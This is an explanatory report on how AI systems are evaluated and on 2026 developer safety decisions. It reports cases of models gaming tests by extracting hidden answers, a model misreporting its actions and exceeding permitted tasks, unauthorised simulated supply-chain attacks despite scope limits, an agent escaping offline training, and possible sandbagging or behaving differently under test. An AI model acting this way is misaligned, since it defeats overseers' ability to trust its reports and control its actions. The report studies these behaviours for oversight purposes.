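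Automated review can find faults in a benchmark cheaply. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) used language models to audit ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark of scientific programming, and its authors confirmed 12 faults, some of which made tasks unsolvable. Auditing 50 complex biology tasks from another benchmark cost less than $15. At that price, a developer has little excuse for relying on a benchmark without checking it first.

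The harness that runs the tests also needs checking. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American research organisation, ran SWE-bench Pro through a shared harness. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how staff found and fixed several faults in the harness, and tested their setup by reproducing the scores OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. Agreement between two harnesses is good evidence that neither has a fault the other lacks, but it could not have revealed the broken tasks, because both harnesses ran the same ones.

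### How much a score can vary

Even a sound benchmark gives an uncertain score. If a system passes a share p of n independent tasks, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 80 per cent on 100 tasks has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, or 4 points, so the 95 per cent interval runs from about 72 to 88. If another system scores 84 per cent on a different 100 tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 5.4 points, and the evaluator can't tell which system is better.

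Related tasks provide less information than independent ones. If the 100 tasks form 20 groups of five that always pass or fail together, the standard error rises to about 9 points. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 projects, so its scores are probably less precise than the formula suggests.

The 4 points can also have different causes. One system might solve the same 80 tasks every time and never solve the other 20, so its score would stay the same between runs but might change on 100 new tasks. Another might have an 80 per cent chance of solving each task, so its score would vary by about 4 points from run to run. Repeated runs help with the second system, but the first needs to be tested on more tasks.

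Identical total scores can also hide differences between runs. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, but only four of them were the same. It solved another four problems in just one run, so an evaluator checking whether the model could solve one of those would have reached a different conclusion depending on the run. The runs also used different tools, so chance may not explain all of the difference.

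### A score that depended on how evaluators treated cheating

The choice of scoring rule can affect a system's score far more than chance does. METR, a non-profit research group, measures AI systems by their 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the system completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

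In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it included code in its intermediate submissions that was designed to reveal the hidden tests.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
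|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

An invented example shows why the estimates differ so much. Suppose a test has ten very long tasks, and the model cheats on five, solves two honestly and fails the other three. Its success rate is 20 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 40 per cent if the evaluator drops the tasks where it cheated, and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. The time horizon depends on where the success rate crosses 50 per cent, so a few scoring decisions on the longest tasks can change it a lot.

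The right rule for scoring cheating depends on the intended use. A company that wants work done within its rules should count cheating as failure. Someone who wants to know the most the model can do learns little from an attempt in which it cheated, because it might have solved the task honestly without the shortcut. The best remedy is to close the shortcut and run the task again.

METR published all three figures and said none was a robust measurement. This is like reporting results from three unconverged meshes with a wide error bar. METR instead used other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR says their review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

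### Whether scores predict results in use

A benchmark can have sound tasks and a precise score and still fail to predict the outcome people want to know about. The best evidence of this comes from biology. AI developers worry that language models could help untrained people learn dangerous laboratory skills. By mid-2025, leading models outperformed experts on tests of biological knowledge, experiment planning and troubleshooting.

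*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this ability carried over to laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave half of them access to models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the other half had only the internet. The researchers chose these models partly for their scores on biology benchmarks, and the models ran without safety classifiers. For eight weeks the participants worked alone on tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence.

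The researchers registered their main measure, completion of three core tasks, in advance. The people who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

| Outcome | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Forecast by experts and experienced forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Completed cell culture, one of the three | 68.8% | 55.3% |
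| Completed cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The models made no detectable difference to the main measure, but the result is imprecise because so few people in either group finished. The 95 per cent interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubled it. If the models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect. As with the cheap temperature sensor, failing to find a difference does not show that the difference is small.

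Other results point to a modest benefit. The group with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In a combined analysis, Hong and colleagues estimated the improvement on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the registered measure. The difference in cell culture was statistically significant only among regular attenders. If the researchers had been free to choose their headline result after the trial, they could have reported this difference.

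The benchmarks and the trial measured different things. A benchmark scores the model's answers to questions written in an expert's terms. In the trial, a novice had to know what to ask, notice when an answer was wrong and carry out the procedure by hand. In the DNA assembly task, the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells. The novices might also have done better with more training in using the models. The trial shows that the benchmark scores were a poor guide to what these novices would achieve, but it cannot separate these explanations.

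Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. Newer models make fewer mistakes with sequences, and people are getting better at using these models. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so it does not measure what a person could do alone.

The same question applies to coding benchmarks. A project's maintainers care whether they can accept a repair, which depends partly on how readable it is and whether it will cause trouble later. Automated tests may check neither. The engineers in OpenAI's second audit found that incomplete repairs could pass some tests, but they were judging the tasks and did not decide whether to accept particular repairs.

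An evaluator could validate a coding score by giving maintainers a mixture of unlabelled human and AI repairs and counting how many they would accept. Suppose an agent passes the tests on 80 per cent of tasks and maintainers accept 60 per cent of the repairs that pass. The agent then produces accepted repairs for 48 per cent of tasks. If a new version passes 88 per cent but maintainers accept only half of those repairs, the benchmark score rises while the share of tasks with accepted repairs falls to 44 per cent.

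### Where the analogy fails

A physics code contains equations that people have tested elsewhere. If a code correctly predicts the wall's temperature at 100 and 300 watts, the laws of heat conduction give a reason to trust it at 200. Jakeman and colleagues contrast this with machine learning, where the relationships learned from data need not reflect causes. No equation connects an AI system's success at repairing one program with its success at repairing another. An evaluator can still sample tasks at random from a defined population, such as last year's faults in one company's software, and estimate the success rate for that population, but the 4-point standard error does not cover tasks of a different kind.

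AI systems also change quickly. Reactor engineers froze the code before they assessed it, but two new models became available to participants during the biology trial, GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. The paper appeared six months after the trial ended. On SWE-bench Pro, the best score rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. A programmer who changes a physics code usually knows which lines changed and which tests to repeat, but further training can alter an AI system's behaviour on tasks that nobody meant to affect. Evaluators should record the exact version they test and repeat at least the most important tests on each new one. Even so, the results of a long trial will often apply to a system that its developer has already replaced.

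Engineers normally know which data they used to tune a simulation model, but developers who train AI models on large parts of the internet may not know whether the training data included the test items. To check this for SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced a task's description and the exact fix when given little more than the task's identification number. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it recalled which release of the software had introduced a feature that the hidden tests required.

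This proves that the models had seen some of the answers, but not how much that raised their scores. One way to estimate the effect is to withhold some answers from the developer. Epoch AI did this with FrontierMath, so OpenAI had the solutions to only some of the problems. On Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52 per cent of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42 per cent of the others. On Tier 4, it solved 25 per cent of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 55 per cent of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant, so there is no clear sign that having the solutions helped, but the withheld set was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

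Finally, an AI system may be able to recognise a test and behave differently during it, whereas a steel plate tears the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment, so the model had the information it would need to behave differently. METR did not measure whether its behaviour changed.

This possibility makes a clean result harder to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured that the model's cheating was easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse behaviour. If a later model shows much less misconduct, its developer may have fixed the problem, or training may have taught the model to avoid detection. Evaluators can plant faults here too, by training a model to misbehave and checking whether their tests catch it, but a model that has learned to hide its misconduct may not resemble the one they trained.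 METR concludes that ordinary tests before release cannot settle the question, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

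## Whether test results change decisions at AI developers

AI developers can rubber-stamp their tests too. An outsider can judge whether a company's tests affect its decisions by asking whether it set its criterion before it saw the result, whether a failure could stop a release or a training run, and whether anyone then fixed the cause and tested again. Several decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 help answer these questions.

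### Safety frameworks as acceptance criteria

Both companies publish safety frameworks: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). In each, the company commits to having certain safeguards in place before going further with a model found to have a dangerous capability.

Such a framework needs one criterion for when a model counts as dangerous and another for when the safeguards are good enough. The second is harder to write in advance because the safeguards may not exist yet. If the framework only requires "sufficient" safeguards, the company can decide what is sufficient after seeing the results. An analyst has the same freedom when nobody wrote down in advance how deep the rod could go into the armour plate.

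Anthropic has made a more specific promise. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reproduces a goal from 19 February 2026 to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model past its safeguards. The method was meant to find at least as many serious jailbreaks as all the outsiders the company pays to look for them combined. Anthropic set a deadline of 1 January 2027 and promised a report comparing the two sets of findings. In October it recorded the goal as complete, after comparing an automated system with outsiders' work between April and September.

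Anthropic wrote down the goal, the test and the deadline before the data existed, so it could have failed in public. But its own staff judged whose findings were "more substantial in aggregate", and missing such a goal does not by itself stop a release.

### The release that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026, but shelved the release on 28 September. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks it had permission to do, without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

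This is the clearest evidence that a test result can stop a release. The launch was only weeks away, and the company's own staff had found the problem. But OpenAI had other reasons for caution. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, and it could keep selling GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. The decision is therefore weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do if a rival were about to overtake it.

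Outsiders also can't tell whether OpenAI set its standard before seeing the results. Jain described safety as involving "a trade-off" and gave no figure. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, but the original news report did not name the evaluations. If the rule was that a new model must do no worse than the last one, anyone with both sets of scores could check whether the model met it. If Jain's team instead decided after seeing the results that they weren't good enough, the decision may have been just as sound, but the team could judge similar results differently next time.

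Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* gives a possible cause. OpenAI had reduced the model's "laziness", its tendency to slack off on difficult tasks. A more persistent model may also be more likely to carry on when it should stop and ask. If that is what happened, OpenAI has to retest both behaviours after any repair and include tasks not used in the repair, as the engineers did with the heated wall. The reports from that week don't describe a retest, though it would have been early for one.

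### The release that went ahead with restrictions

GPT-6 Astra itself had an alarming result a few weeks earlier. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that the model might reach the Preparedness Framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Mint describes such a model as able to find new weaknesses and work out how to attack secure systems without step-by-step human help. OpenAI confirmed the rating at the start of September and then limited advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow.

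In this case the threshold came before the test result, and reaching it changed what OpenAI released and to whom. Engineers do much the same when they narrow a code's permitted use after it predicts wrongly.

OpenAI also tested some of its repairs by rerunning jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, which it kept as permanent tests. Its claim that its normal safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face attack is weaker evidence, because it rests on tests that staff ran after they knew what the agents had done.

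Other bad results did not stop the release of GPT-6 Astra. Before the public launch, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model in simulated supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker corrupts software that other people rely on. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In some tests it continued even after AISI had told it that anything not listed as in scope was off limits.

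In OpenAI's own evaluations, GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both this finding and AISI's could be right. AISI ran its tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have detected that it was in a simulation. A more capable model will also complete more of the attacks it starts, so the rise from 6.3 to 29.2 per cent does not separate skill from willingness to attack. Counting attempted and completed attacks separately would help to distinguish the two. But neither greater skill nor missing safeguards explains why the model ignored an explicit instruction.

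It was also harder for people to monitor what the model was doing. The Stack quotes Micah Carroll, who works on preparedness at OpenAI, describing "an important decrease in monitorability" and calling for developers to agree on shared limits. Without a limit, no result on monitorability could count as a failure. On 30 November OpenAI proposed that developers should show sufficient safeguards before passing each of several capability thresholds. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that the criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. The proposal comes too late for GPT-6 Astra, but it could constrain later models if the companies agree on a numerical limit before they test them.

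### Pauses after incidents

Developers also stopped training runs in 2026, mostly because something had already gone wrong. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be offline during training found a way to reach a public chatbot. Mint reports that a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it added precautions. It later said the pause came at "a real competitive cost".

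Anthropic had earlier paused some training after Claude models took unauthorised actions during tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved teams to other work and that each team had to meet security exit criteria before returning. Exit criteria are useful because they define what counts as a finished repair before people become impatient to restart.

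These pauses were costly and probably sincere. But an incident means that earlier tests missed a problem or that nobody acted on what they found. Stopping after an incident is therefore weaker evidence that test results change decisions than stopping because of a warning sign in a test, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

### The change to Anthropic's pause commitment

Earlier versions of the RSP committed Anthropic to pause training or deployment if it could not apply the safeguards that a model's capabilities required. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that unconditional commitment.

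In the revised policy, Anthropic attributes the change to "a collective action problem". The old policy required the company to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Anthropic argues that if it paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

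An example shows both the strength and the drawback of this argument. Suppose two companies have similar models. Releasing either one alone would create a 0.5 per cent chance of a catastrophic attack, while releasing both would create a 0.6 per cent chance, because an attacker who has one gains little from the other. The acceptable limit for each model is 0.2 per cent.

| Models released | Chance of a catastrophic attack |
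|---|---|
| Both | 0.6% |
| One | 0.5% |
| Neither | 0% |

Under a rule like the old one, each company would have to hold its model back. But if only one does so, the risk falls by just 0.1 points, and that company loses its customers. If each company instead counts only the risk its own model adds, each model is below the limit and both companies release their models, although the world would be much safer if neither did.

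Anthropic's argument is therefore reasonable for one company acting alone. But it makes the criterion depend on how Anthropic's rivals behave, and every company can use the same reasoning to loosen its own criterion. Oreskes and colleagues worried about the same kind of loosening at Yucca Mountain.

The new policy has some protection against this. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic must now publish Risk Reports that assess the overall risk and the risk its own models add, and give its reasons for continuing. It can use them to say publicly that the risk from the whole industry is unacceptably high, even if it decides to proceed. When the decision rests partly on added risk, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors, must approve it. These steps make the decision easier to criticise, but the people who approve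 it are still part of Anthropic's own governance.

Anthropic also revised its promise openly and gave a reason, which is more than many engineering projects do when they loosen a tolerance. But the reason was not new, since Anthropic already had competitors when it published the first version in 2023. It should have said from the start that it would keep the promise only if they did the same.

Anthropic later slowed down even without the old promise. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had also delayed the start of its next model's training from November to January, and would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on later ones. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap”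 on superintelligence* (2026) adds that smaller research projects continued and that Amodei said he would extend the delay if security progress was not satisfactory by January.

Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay. The delay shows that Anthropic can stop before anything has gone wrong, even without an unconditional commitment to do so. But the company chose both when to stop and what standard to meet before restarting, and it could have decided otherwise without breaking its policy. The delay may also have cost less than expected. Anthropic had gone public 11 days earlier, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that its shares rose on the news.

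According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic intends to publish a framework covering the speed of research as well as the release of dangerous models. The framework will amount to an acceptance criterion only if it specifies a result that would make Anthropic slow down.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access to Anthropic, similar to what its employees have. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would do the same. These embedded evaluators would see how the companies train models and make decisions, whereas most external testers see only a finished or nearly finished model.

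Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first such team in October. The team is from METR, the non-profit that measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November, including METR and Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers. The table compares these arrangements with AISI's tests.

| Evaluator | What it sees | What it can publish | Who decides on release |
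|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, testing GPT-6 Astra | The model before its public launch | Published its results | OpenAI |
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Its findings, with narrow redactions that it may dispute in public | Anthropic |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a Risk Report | What Anthropic approves | Anthropic |
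| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | Two reports, with confidential details redacted | OpenAI |

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a Reuters report, says that METR has six people at Anthropic, with company computers and office space. It also says that SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, has the lowest of three levels of access, and that Anthropic may raise it later.

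Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI with a team of six, testing four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions and that monitors would detect reasoning about doing so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that access tailored to each assessment falls short of what Altman promised. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can report any refusal to confirm.

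The right to publish was in dispute until shortly before these agreements. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, another Reuters report, published in The Indian Express, cites two people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text. But readers may need that information to judge the risk.

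The companies also choose their evaluators. British taxpayers fund AISI, and METR reported in August that it had raised funding commitments of about $71 million in six months. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with developers.

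When an AI developer picks its own evaluators and approves their reports, the arrangement is close to the one the Gujarat trial replaced, in which factories chose their own auditors. METR's right to publish without approval is a clear improvement, but Anthropic still chose METR.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) makes a stronger criticism, arguing that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to AI company employees, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. METR itself has disclosed those ties. The essay appeared a month before the October agreement, so it could not consider the publication rights in that agreement. Its point about authority still holds, because METR can embarrass Anthropic but cannot stop a release.

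Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, while admitting that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank examiner works for a government agency that can give the bank orders. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on the companies' decisions.

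### Voluntary pledges and legal duties

Leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September, pledging to work with external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company could still release a model after an auditor objected to it.

Illinois will require large developers to have audits from 2028, but an audit can still be a formality if nobody has to act on its findings. In the reactor piping case, the NRC had the power to act on what it found.

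In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes giving a regulator power closer to the NRC's. He wants federal law to require testing and auditing. UA.News reports that under his plan, government agencies or licensed independent organisations would review models, and the regulator could ban the release of any model that proved too dangerous. The decision would then be made by someone who does not profit from the launch. Amodei's support carries some weight because the law would bind his own company, though it would also bind his competitors.

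### The case for internal testing

Developers have good arguments for doing much of the testing themselves. Their staff know how they trained a model, what problems came up and where it is likely to fail. The test that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra was internal, whereas AISI's alarming result did not stop GPT-6 Astra. In a 2025 review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR relied partly on internal documents, written answers and interviews that Anthropic provided. An outsider without that help would have had much less to examine.

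This is a stronger argument for giving outsiders more access than for leaving the decision to insiders, because the people who know a system best work for the company that needs to sell it.

Developers can also fairly point out that a long record of passes may be correct, as it may have been for the code that passed 40 comparisons. Suppose 900 of every 1,000 models that reach the final tests are safe to release, and the tests fail 80 per cent of the unsafe models and 5 per cent of the safe ones. Then 855 safe models and 20 unsafe ones pass, so about 98 per cent of the models that pass are safe.

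But suppose the unsafe models learn to behave well whenever they recognise a test, so the tests catch only 20 per cent of them.

| | Tests catch 80% of unsafe models | Tests catch 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Safe models that pass | 855 | 855 |
| Unsafe models that pass | 20 | 80 |
| Total passes | 875 | 935 |
| Share of passes that are safe | 98% | 91% |

The poorer tests produce more passes, but a pass is now only weak evidence of safety, since 90 per cent of the models were safe before anyone tested them. OpenAI has acknowledged a risk of this kind. In documentation for GPT-6 Astra quoted by Transformer, it warns that if the model secretly tried to underperform on tests, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Knowing the system better does not solve this problem if the company's own experts can't detect the deception.

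### What outsiders cannot learn from public records

The public knows about GPT-6.1 Astra because OpenAI spoke about it. Companies may well talk about a cancelled release, which makes them look responsible, but they have much less reason to mention a failed test they decided to ignore. Outsiders therefore don't know how many tests failed, so they can't calculate how often a failed test changes a decision.

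A developer can also keep changing a model until it passes the test. Suppose the changes don't remove the fault, but each new version has a 30 per cent chance of passing by luck. After five versions, the chance that at least one has passed is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. A reader who sees only the final result can't tell that model from one whose developer found and fixed the fault.

The records an auditor would want from a simulation team, such as dated criteria and a full log of tests, would settle these questions if they came from AI developers. Embedded evaluators may be able to see them. Without revealing how any model works, METR and Apollo could publish how many tests failed before a release, how many of those failures led to a repair and a retest, and how many the company accepted.
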